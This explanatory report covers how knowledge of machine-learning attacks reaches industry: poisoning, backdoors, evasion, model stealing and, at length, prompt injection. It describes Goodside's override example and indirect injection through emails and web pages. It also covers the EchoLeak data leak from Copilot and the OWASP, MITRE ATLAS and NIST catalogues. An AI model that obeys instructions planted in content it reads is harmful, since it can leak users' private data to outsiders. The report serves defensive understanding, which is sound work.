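# Industry awareness of security weaknesses in machine-learning systems: how the knowledge spreads and why it is or is not acted on

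## What the weaknesses are, and the steps from hearing of one to acting on it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning (ML) systems and of defences against them. An ML system, such as a spam filter or a customer-service chatbot, is a trained model together with the data, software and people that turn its output into a decision or an action. Researchers have published attacks on such systems since at least 2004. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and mid-2024. Companies have moved more slowly. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, three secured their ML systems, although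 most of the sample worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and banking.

### Training, use, and where each attack enters

In the most common kind of training, developers collect examples labeled with the right answer, such as a million emails each marked "spam" or "legitimate". A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) write this as finding parameters ω such that f(X, ω) = Y, where f is the model, X the training inputs and Y their labels. The developers hope that f(Xₜ, ω) ≈ Yₜ will then hold for the new inputs Xₜ that the model receives in use, where Yₜ are the right answers. Most of the attacks tamper with or extract a term in these two expressions.

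Data poisoning means tampering with training inputs or their labels before a model is trained. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, the attacker sends spam containing many words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter trains on these messages as examples of spam, learns to associate those words with spam, and blocks so much legitimate mail that it becomes useless.

A backdoor is poisoning that takes effect only on chosen inputs. In the best-known demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and gave those images a label of their choosing. The trained classifier then gave that label to any image with the patch. It classified other images normally, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

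An evasion attack alters the model's input, Xₜ, but not the model itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have made a vision model misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which small change to the input will change the output most. Without a copy, the attacker can send trial inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries.

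In model stealing, an attacker copies a model by sending it many inputs, recording the answers, and training a second model on the pairs. The target might be a paid online service that estimates credit risk. The copy is seldom exact, but it can do the same job about as well, and the attacker can also use it to prepare evasion attacks in private.

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained its model on patients with a rare disease, then learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. The simplest version uses the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on an example. Training lowers the loss on the examples in the training data, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss on a record falls below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples.

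Prompt injection is specific to language models. The model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's message, and any emails or web pages the application has fetched as a single run of text. Nothing reliably separates the instructions from the material the model is supposed to work on. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an outsider can exploit this without direct access to the application, by planting instructions where the model will later read them. For example, a stranger might send a customer an email containing an order to forward the customer's other mail to an outside address. An assistant with access to the mailbox may comply when it reads the message.

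### How they differ from ordinary software bugs

The Code Red worm of 2001 exploited what Kumar and colleagues describe as an error in a single line of code in Microsoft's web-server software. Engineers can find and correct such a line, then send the correction to everyone who runs the program. A spam filter that lets a doctored message through may have no faulty line. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of a workshop of security and ML specialists, traces such weaknesses to the interaction between training data and training algorithm. They are therefore hard to predict before training has finished, and afterwards there are too many possible inputs to test them all. For prompt injection, *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) calculates that an attacker who controls 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000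 can write (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ different texts.

A program either has a buffer overflow, the kind of flaw Code Red used, or it doesn't, but errors in ML are a matter of degree. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) stresses that everyone expects a model to make some errors, and a filter that misjudges one message in a thousand is working as its makers intended. One fooled output therefore proves little. The important question is how easily an attacker can produce errors on demand, and no agreed line separates a tolerable rate from a vulnerability. It can even be unclear what counts as an attack, and Musser and colleagues give the example of a person who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera.

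The weaknesses also recur from one model to the next. An attacker can train a substitute model and craft adversarial examples against it, and these often fool the real target too, probably because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories. Researchers used such a substitute to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint. So a customer who changes suppliers may buy the same weakness again. However, a particular attack may stop working within days if a company retrains its model constantly or tunes a separate version for each device. The general weakness usually remains after retraining, even when the attacker has to find a new way to exploit it.

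The last difference is that owners of ML systems mostly have to settle for mitigating a weakness instead of fixing it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm but leaves the flaw in place. Retraining can be expensive, can make the model worse on ordinary inputs, and may not remove the weakness. Musser and colleagues expected that some owners would knowingly keep vulnerable systems online. News of an ordinary bug often comes with an update to install, but an engineer who hears of evasion has to decide how much error to accept and how much to spend on reducing it.

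### When researchers found them, and what industry remembers

| Year | Weakness | Early target |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Evasion | Spam filters |
| 2006 | Data poisoning | Software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms |
| 2008 | Membership inference | Published statistics on genetic data |
| 2013 | Evasion of deep neural networks | Image classifiers |
| 2016 | Model stealing | Commercial online prediction services |
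| 2017 | Backdoors; membership inference against ML models | Image classifiers; commercial prediction services |
| 2022 | Prompt injection by the user | Applications built on the language model GPT-3 |
| 2023 | Prompt injection by a third party | Bing's chatbot, among others |

When research on these attacks began depends on how the subject is defined. Vassilev and colleagues go back as far as a theoretical paper of 1988. Most people outside the field first heard of the subject around 2014, when the work on image classifiers became famous. Biggio and Roli (2017) complain in *Wild Patterns* that many papers on deep networks treated that work as the beginning and rediscovered things that specialists in spam and malware already knew. Knowledge of these attacks was spreading poorly between groups of researchers before the question of industry awareness arose.

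One incident that did become widely known involved Tay, an experimental chatbot that imitated a young American woman. Microsoft put it on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March 2016. The bot's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). Some users fed it abuse. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was parroting racial and political provocations and then generating its own. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Vanian's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016) reports that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, had apologised by Friday.

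Vassilev and colleagues call Tay the first real-world example of poisoning because the bot updated itself from its conversations in real time. That is probably right for some of what it wrote, but some of its output only repeated users' words, which does not involve learning from them. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse the bot's "commenting skills". Peter Lee took responsibility but, as the BBC's Dave Lee (2016) noted in *Tay*, did not explain the exact vulnerability. It remains unclear how much of the episode was poisoning and how much was misuse of a repeat function.

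When Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which single attack would damage them most, ten chose poisoning, more than chose any other. Two chose adversarial examples, which academics had studied most. The interviewers thought Microsoft's chatbot Tay might be the reason, and one financial technology firm, whose models recommend products to its users, mentioned Tay by name. The Tay incident was real, but remembering it does not help the firm much in working out whether strangers could also influence what its own models learn.

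### From hearing to acting

Hearing of a weakness is the first of four steps. A practitioner, meaning anyone in industry who builds, runs or secures ML systems, must then understand how the attack works, judge whether it applies to their system, and act by changing that system or the way people use it.

Researchers have found practitioners stuck at each step. Only five of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft interviews reported a working knowledge of adversarial ML. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups and found that many did not distinguish these attacks from ordinary computer security. For example, a person might start a sentence talking about evasion and end it talking about cryptographic keys. In the survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues,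 respondents who called an attack irrelevant often said that the way they had deployed their system made it infeasible. All 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it.

A team can be right to stop before acting, for example if it understands an attack and correctly concludes that nobody could carry it out. A team can also defend against an attack it has never heard of. Engineers may limit queries to keep a server from overloading, and the limit also slows down model stealing.

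Two invented examples show how a team might respond to hearing of a weakness. The filter team runs a regional internet provider's spam filter, which retrains every night on messages that customers have marked as spam or not spam. The assistant team works for a software company and sells a tool that reads customers' incoming email, summarises it, searches old messages and drafts replies. The tool runs on a language model rented from a larger firm.

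The filter team knows evasion well, though perhaps not under that name. Spammers have long misspelt giveaway words and padded their messages with innocent ones, and in 2005, as Biggio and Roli recount, they began to put their text inside images, where filters could not read it. Poisoning is less familiar. To poison the filter, an attacker needs only a large number of accounts and the "not spam" button. The team may see only a rise in complaints, and if nobody mentions poisoning, it never gets past the first step. An engineer who does hear the word at a conference may think it means breaking into the training database, and conclude that passwords and access controls have dealt with it.

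Once she understands that, she has to judge whether anyone would bother to attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe campaigns against Gmail, at about the time of Tay, in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. A regional provider is a less valuable target, so the team might reasonably decide that it is safe, or might assume so without checking how many reports a single account can file. If it decides that the risk is real, it could test each night's model on a fixed set of trusted messages and throw out reports that lower the accuracy. This would take weeks of work and slow the response to new spam, and a manager with other deadlines may postpone it indefinitely.

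The assistant team has less excuse for not having heard of its weakness. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has ranked prompt injection first for applications built on language models in every edition since 2023. Still, developers who came from ordinary mail software may never have opened the list. If they have, they may test for customers typing mischievous requests into the tool, when the dangerous text comes from whoever emails the customer. Or they may think of SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers prevent that by passing commands and data to the database separately, which they can't do with a language model.

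Next the team may reason that the tool only drafts replies and that a person presses "send". That is a fair argument until, half a year later, the company adds automatic replies and nobody reopens the question. The tool now combines private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Damianakis and Psounis report a working assumption among practitioners that no behaviour of the model can make an assistant with all three safe. In 2025 a flaw named EchoLeak allowed attackers to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without a single click by the victim. Filters and extra training make a successful injection less likely but still possible, so the safer course is to remove the automatic replies or part of the access to the mailbox. Even if the team accepts this, it may well leave those features in because customers are paying for them.

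There are four main explanations for why so many teams do nothing about these weaknesses. Engineers may never hear of the attacks, or may hear of them in a form they misunderstand. The attacks may rarely matter, in which case many of the teams that ignore them have judged their risks correctly. Engineers may have no incentive to act, because their organisations neither reward the work nor penalise its absence. Or the available defences may not be worth adopting, because teams would give up more in accuracy, money or features than they would gain in protection.

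## How general knowledge of attacks reaches engineering teams

Engineering teams can learn about attacks on ML systems from news and podcasts, research papers, public catalogues, conferences and hacking contests, courses, testing toolkits, and documentation from the companies whose models they rent. Writers for these channels borrow heavily from one another, so an attack that starts in a blog post may become a news story, then a catalogue entry, then an automated test. Each version leaves something out but is usually easier to use than the last. Prompt injection has been through nearly all of these channels since 2022, and most of the steps can be dated.

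### Posts, news and podcasts

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted on Twitter about experiments with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI rented to other companies. Goodside asked the model to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and write "Haha pwned!!" instead. The model followed the instruction in the text, even when Goodside's request warned that the text might contain such tricks. The next day Simon Willison, a software developer, named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He pointed out that companies were already building products by joining their own instructions and a customer's text into one string, which made the model's behaviour a security problem for anyone who built on GPT-3.

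Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which most web programmers know. Hackaday's *What's old is new again* (2022) opened with the same comparison four days after his post. The comparison made the attack easy to understand, but it also suggested that the fix for SQL injection, separating commands from data, would work here too. Willison hoped that OpenAI could offer something similar. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models. Readers who never returned to the post could still believe that a fix was coming.

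A public failure helped spread news of the attack. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to promise to overthrow the president. *16th September 2022* (Willison, 2022) linked to a story about the bot in the technology magazine Ars Technica. By the following day, Willison (2022) had also talked about the attack on The Changelog, a podcast for programmers. News was the fastest channel, and people can remember a news story for years, as they did with Tay. But Ars Technica's headline was about "pranksters", who were the bot's own users, so a company whose tool was open only to its staff could easily have decided that it had nothing to worry about.

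According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the AI safety company privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt the same day. Preamble published its report on 22 September, after the attack had become public. OpenAI therefore knew about the attack four months before the public did, but the private report did not help the companies that were building products on GPT-3 during that time.

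### Research papers

The news coverage missed the more dangerous form of the attack, in which an outsider supplies the instructions. Greshake and colleagues described it in February 2023, five months after Willison's post. In one test they used Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and instructions on the page worked even when the user could not see them. Greshake and colleagues also described harms that could follow, including data theft, fraud, false summaries, and an email assistant that passes the malicious message on to everyone it writes to. The attacker needs little skill or money, because the attack consists of ordinary sentences.

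A paper of this kind gives the fullest account of who could attack, what they would need access to, and what would happen next, which an engineer needs to know to judge whether an attack applies to a particular product. However, the demonstrations were qualitative, so they showed that the attack worked on Bing but not how often it would work elsewhere. Papers are also hard to keep up with, because about 60 appear each week by Vassilev and colleagues' count, and few product teams have anyone whose job is to read them.

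### OWASP's list of ten risks

Catalogues exist largely to save engineers that reading. Steve Wilson, then an executive at the software security company Contrast Security, started the one for language-model applications. He recounts in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* how he collected papers and blog posts in spring 2023 and had ChatGPT summarise them. He then gave ChatGPT examples from OWASP's older list of website risks and asked for a draft in the same format. Wilson sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the first website list in 2001, and Williams encouraged him to continue, though Wilson hadn't mentioned that ChatGPT had written most of it.

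OWASP approved the project in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. A team of nearly 500 people, more than 125 of them active, wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting, rather than simply adopting the machine's draft (OWASP, 2023). They published version 1.0 on 1 August 2023, less than a year after Goodside's posts, with prompt injection in first place. The ranking reflected the voters' judgement, and OWASP did not check it against a record of attacks until 2026.

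The 2023 entry for prompt injection is about three pages long. It explains the direct and indirect forms and gives examples, such as a job applicant who hides text in a CV instructing the model to recommend them. It then says developers should limit what the model can reach, require the user's approval before the application sends or deletes email, mark outside text as untrusted, treat the model itself as an untrusted user, and periodically review its inputs and outputs. The approval requirement would have given the assistant team a reason not to add automatic replies. OWASP also states that no foolproof prevention exists within the model. Four of the entry's twelve references are academic papers, including one by Greshake and colleagues, and most of the others are blog posts.

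This was a large gain for a developer with an afternoon to spare, but the entry also conflated direct prompt injection with "jailbreaking", which usually means getting a model to produce content that its maker trained it to refuse. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison discussed the common mistake of confusing moderation, which stops a model from saying bad things, with security, which stops an attacker from making the model leak data or misuse its tools. A team that makes this mistake may test its email assistant for offensive replies but never test how it responds to an email containing malicious instructions.

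OWASP has since revised the list twice, for 2025 and 2026:

| Risk | What it means | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hostile instructions in text that the model reads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Flaws in models, data or software from other suppliers | 5 | 3 | 4 |
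| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (2023: model denial of service) | Users can run up unlimited computing | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (2023: overreliance) | People or programs act on false output | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | Users can extract text meant to stay hidden | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in databases that supply text to the model | – | 8 | 9 |
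| Improper output handling | Other software accepts the model's output unchecked | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | Flaws in add-ons that the model can call | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | Copying or stealing the model | 10 | – | – |

A risk's rank can change without the risk becoming more or less dangerous. Improper output handling fell from second to tenth, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points out that the 2026 entry is broader than the old one and fell because other risks had become more urgent. Model theft lost its own entry in 2025, so engineers now have to look for it under unbounded consumption, a heading that suggests high costs rather than theft.

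The 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten is the first to use incident data. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify, and gave the incidents a quarter of the weight and the vote three-quarters. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten if OWASP had used the incidents alone. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that "teams fight injection hard", so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if few attackers used prompt injection or if victims seldom noticed it. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data.

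OWASP (2026) reported more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in its first 48 hours and 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures are good for a security document but small compared with the tens of millions of people who write software, and some people may have downloaded the file without reading it. The figures come from a press release that also announced four new sponsors, including firms that sell AI security products.

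Many more people probably learn about the list second-hand. Real Python, a teaching site for programmers, explains it in *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and Spring, the editorial director of the trade publication SC Media, announced a partnership to widen the list's reach. Readers do not necessarily rank the risks as the list does. In Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, an online poll that used the 2023 categories, 40% of 169 participants picked insecure output handling as a leading concern and 13% picked prompt injection. The participants were self-selected, so the poll is weak evidence about engineers in general.

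### MITRE ATLAS

OWASP writes mainly for developers, while MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, writes more for the staff who defend a company's networks. Many of these staff already use ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods hackers use to break into computer systems. In October 2020 MITRE and Microsoft launched a counterpart for machine learning, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE later renamed ATLAS. It sorts attacks by stage, from "reconnaissance", when the attacker gathers information, to "impact", when the damage occurs. Each stage contains numbered techniques, with links to mitigations and case studies.

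Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051 in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). MITRE created the entry on 25 October 2023, nearly three months after OWASP's first list. It describes injection as a way to gain a foothold for further steps in an attack, an idea that network defenders know well. The entry has direct and indirect forms, and in November 2025 MITRE added a "triggered" form, in which the instructions wait for a user action or system event. Jailbreaking has its own entry, so a reader of ATLAS is less likely to confuse it with prompt injection than a reader of OWASP's 2023 list.

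MITRE also rates each technique as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", depending on whether it has worked in research, on a realistic system, or in a real attack. Engineers cannot get this information from a ranking by vote. In the July 2026 version, direct injection is rated "realized" and indirect injection only "demonstrated". The second rating is open to dispute, because Microsoft's security response centre considers indirect injection one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents, according to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026).

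Large companies do much of the work of keeping ATLAS up to date. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 contributors, including Microsoft, Siemens, Verizon, JPMorganChase and four other banks. Their joint project, whose latest phase ended in April 2026, helped add or update more than 45 techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS also moved to monthly releases, which makes it the most frequently updated of the three main catalogues.

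There is less evidence of ATLAS's reach than of OWASP's. MITRE has mentioned collaboration with well over 100 organisations, but that is a count of contributors, not users. Inside Cybersecurity quotes Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, who led the 2020 interviews with 28 organisations, calling ATLAS the "de facto Rosetta Stone for security professionals". His view is hardly independent, because Microsoft helped create ATLAS. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK included techniques that focus on AI, so security staff who never open ATLAS may come across them there.

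A team that reads only one of these two catalogues will miss some of what the other covers. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's ten risks and found a substantial but uneven match. Some of OWASP's categories had few cases in ATLAS, while OWASP's list left out the steps that attackers take to prepare. In ATLAS, those steps include searching published research for attacks that already work on the victim's kind of model. Attackers can use the same papers and blog posts as defenders, and they need to find only one attack that works.

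### NIST's taxonomy

OWASP's list would be of little help to the filter team because their spam filter is not a language model. ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), both cover older kinds of model as well as language models. Vassilev and colleagues, who come from government, universities and companies, wrote the taxonomy mainly to give the field a common set of terms. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker interferes, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

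The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy divides indirect prompt injection by the attacker's goal, such as stopping the application from working, making it produce wrong output, or extracting private data. It reviews proposed defences, cites the papers behind them, and suggests that designers assume injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text. Engineers can trace its claims to the evidence more easily than those in OWASP's list. However, the taxonomy is long and is updated less often than ATLAS, which now changes every month. NIST published the first full edition in January 2024 and the next in March 2025. The taxonomy also doesn't rank attacks, so teams have to decide for themselves where to start.

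References in other catalogues give a rough idea of how widely AI 100-2, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, is used. Invicti lists the nine other frameworks to which OWASP's 2026 edition maps its ten risks. Two are NIST documents, a general guide to managing AI risk and its supplement on generative AI, but AI 100-2 is not on the list. This suggests people in industry know NIST better for its advice on managing risk than for its taxonomy.

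### Conferences, contests and courses

Conference speakers can show an attack working on a live product, which may be more persuasive than a catalogue entry. Contests go further by letting people try the attacks themselves. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked language models from eight companies at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. HackAPrompt, an online contest the same year, collected more than 600,000 hostile prompts, which the organisers published for researchers. Both events were large, but they drew people who already wanted to attack a chatbot. In most of the tasks, contestants also typed their attacks directly into the model, so they practised the form of attack that the 2022 news stories had covered rather than the one that threatens an email assistant.

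University courses go deeper but reach fewer working engineers. Battista Biggio, who co-wrote *Wild Patterns*, teaches one on ML security at the University of Cagliari and puts the material online. A course can explain why attacks work, which helps with weaknesses nobody has found yet. But anyone who graduated before September 2022 cannot have heard of prompt injection at university. They are more likely to have learned about it from a book such as Wilson's or a tutorial site such as Real Python, both of which draw on OWASP's list.

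### Testing toolkits

Toolkits turn attacks from papers into code that engineers can run, so engineers no longer need to understand the mathematics of an attack to find out whether it works on their system. In 2016, academic and company researchers released CleverHans, one of the first toolkits, which let users try evasion attacks on their own image classifiers. IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in 2018, and it now also covers poisoning, model stealing and membership inference. For language models, engineers can use garak, a free scanner from 2023, or PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024. Download counts don't reliably show how many engineers use a toolkit, because companies' automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

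Cunningham and Dotter describe a similar effort at MITRE, which has scripts that attack an organisation's chatbot with prompt injection and let the user choose which model to test. MITRE plans to connect the scripts to Caldera, its tool for rehearsing attacks on networks, which would add prompt injection to drills that security teams already run.

A team whose system passes the tests may wrongly conclude that it is safe. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil is in the Context* that people wrongly treat prompt injection as a single attack. They identify nine ways in which injections differ, each with two options, such as whether the text is visible to the user and whether the attack alters the assistant's memory. These form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of options, for a total of 144. Most of the nine standard test sets they examined covered only a small part of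 this range, and all nine together missed 13% of the combinations, or about 19. When they altered 40 existing test cases to fill such gaps, they found successful attacks that the original cases had not revealed.

The context matters as much as the injected text. If a document contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below", an assistant should carry it out if the user asked it to follow the document's instructions, but not if the user asked for a summary. In 2022 Willison gave the attack a single name, "prompt injection", which made it possible to warn people about it. Because that name covers many kinds of attack, by 2026 a vendor could advertise protection against "prompt injection" after testing only a few of them.

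### Vendors' documentation

Developers have to read some of the documentation for a platform or model to use it, so documentation can reach people who have never heard of OWASP. Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* is Google's advice to people who write phone apps. It gives examples, such as a task manager whose model an attacker tricks into deleting every task, and calls mitigation "a complex challenge". One of its strategies is to set clear rules for the model by defining its role and limits. That may help with today's models, but in Goodside's second experiment, in the first days after the attack became public, a model had already failed to follow such a rule. A developer who only sets such rules will have a weaker defence than the one OWASP recommended in 2023, which was to limit what the model can do.

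Vendors decide how prominently to mention a weakness in their own products, and they have a reason not to lead with it. OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in assistant, in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch post mostly referred readers to a technical document from July about a different feature. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, then discussed prompt injection by name in a long post on Twitter. A customer who read only the announcement would have learned little of what the company knew.

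Products still differ widely in how well they protect their users. Huang and colleagues examined seven widely used programs, most of them for writing code, that connect a language model to outside tools. They studied attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before deciding how to use the tool. Based on published reports, they rated the risk low to medium for Claude Desktop and Claude Code, medium to high for Cursor, and high for Cline. Their own tests also found large differences. Prompt injection had been first on OWASP's list for more than two years by then, and companies that build AI tools for programmers are among the most likely to have seen it.

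### How sound the research is

All these channels depend on the quality of the original findings. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined the 72 papers centred on language models that eight leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two of a team of fifteen researchers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, and every paper had at least one. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained, so most readers would have had no warning.

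Several of the pitfalls affect what an engineer can take from a paper. "Model ambiguity" means that a paper does not identify the exact version of a model, though a name such as ChatGPT covers many versions. In one experiment, Evertz and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaking changed between versions of the same model and when they compressed it to run on cheaper hardware. The "surrogate fallacy" is to test one model and draw conclusions about others. "Data leakage" means that the model saw the test questions during training. When the researchers deliberately leaked 20% of the test data, the score rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to make a mediocre method look good.

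The headline finding is less serious than it sounds. Only about half of the papers study the safety of language models or attacks on them, and the rest use language models for other security work, such as finding bugs in code. Papers on finding and repairing bugs had the most pitfalls on average. The reviewers also counted pitfalls that were only likely or affected only part of a paper, and some pitfalls are unavoidable when a company keeps its training data secret.

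One clear success on a real product, like the one Greshake and colleagues had with Bing, is enough to show that an attack is possible, and no statistical error would undo it. The pitfalls do much more to weaken claims about how often an attack works or how many attacks a defence stops. A team choosing between two filters for its email assistant needs these figures, so it would be wise to repeat the tests on the version of the model it rents.

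## How individual flaws are reported and published

A catalogue of attacks describes prompt injection in general, but an engineer won't learn from it that the email tool on her own server has a particular flaw, or that an update for it came out yesterday. News of specific flaws in ordinary software spreads through a separate system of private reports, public identifying numbers and automatic scanners, and it often reaches engineers who were not looking for it. Since about 2020, security specialists have tried to use the same system for ML weaknesses. It works fairly well for flaws in the software around a model, but mostly does not work for weaknesses in the model itself.

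### The process for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher discovers that an overlong request makes a web server run an attacker's code. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, she reports the flaw privately to the vendor and agrees to an embargo, a period in which she will not publish. The vendor's engineers reproduce the flaw and write a fix. On an agreed date, the vendor releases the update with an advisory, and the researcher can publish her findings. The process is voluntary, apart from any legal duties.

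The flaw also gets a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public register of known software flaws. Organisations called numbering authorities, many of them software vendors, assign the numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to assign one to the authority closest to the product, usually its vendor. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or does not respond for 72 hours, a more senior body decides whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability. The finished record must identify an affected product and link to a public page about the flaw.

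Software can look up these numbers. For example, a scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can immediately report that the server has CVE-2017-9788 and needs an update. US government rules tell agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, and according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, people usually take that to mean flaws with a CVE number. A number therefore helps engineers learn about a flaw and often means they must act on it.

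Most records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which a formula calculates from the scorer's answers to eight questions. Four are about how easy the attack is, for instance whether it works over a network and whether the victim has to do anything. One is about whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, and three are about how badly the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. A score of 9.0 or above is rated "critical".

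Some vendors pay for reports through a bug bounty. The bounty's policy lists which products and flaws are "in scope", or eligible for a reward. Other vendors accept reports without paying, and some only publish an email address.

### EchoLeak, from report to fix

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through this whole process. Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. In January 2025 they found that an outsider could make it leak a company's data by emailing an employee. Copilot would follow instructions hidden in the message to gather internal information and send it outside the company.

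Aim reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft's security response centre. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim withheld its findings until 11 June, when Microsoft had finished. Microsoft said that no customers had been harmed and that none needed to do anything.

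Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the time it took to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about the problem. Greshake and colleagues had published their attack on Microsoft's own Bing Chat almost two years before Aim's report. In August 2024, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* recorded that Johann Rehberger and other researchers had found a way to steal data from Copilot, also using prompt injection, and that Microsoft had patched it. If Gruss is right, some parts of Microsoft had not learned what others had known for years. His account is one-sided, since Aim sells protection for AI agents, but it does not make Aim's product look better.

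The public record of the Copilot flaw is CVE-2025-32711. The copy kept by GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, describes the flaw in a single sentence about "AI command injection". It has a dash in the field for the affected version and tags Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service". Microsoft runs Copilot on its own computers and can change it at any time, so customers have no version to check and no update to install. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

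Microsoft rated the Copilot flaw 9.3, or "critical", while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5. Both considered the attack easy, which gave 3.9 points. The NVD counted only the loss of confidential data, worth 3.6 points, for a total of 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. Microsoft also counted some damage to integrity and judged that the harm spread beyond the flawed component. This raised the impact to 4.7 and multiplied the total by 1.08, giving 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3. Such spread is hard to judge for an assistant like Copilot, which is designed to access mail, files and chats, because the boundary between it and other components is not obvious.

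The same page gives an automated estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 the estimate was about 7%, higher than for 94% of other flaws, although Microsoft had finished its fix 17 months earlier. Such forecasts make more sense for programs that customers install themselves, because old versions stay in use for years.

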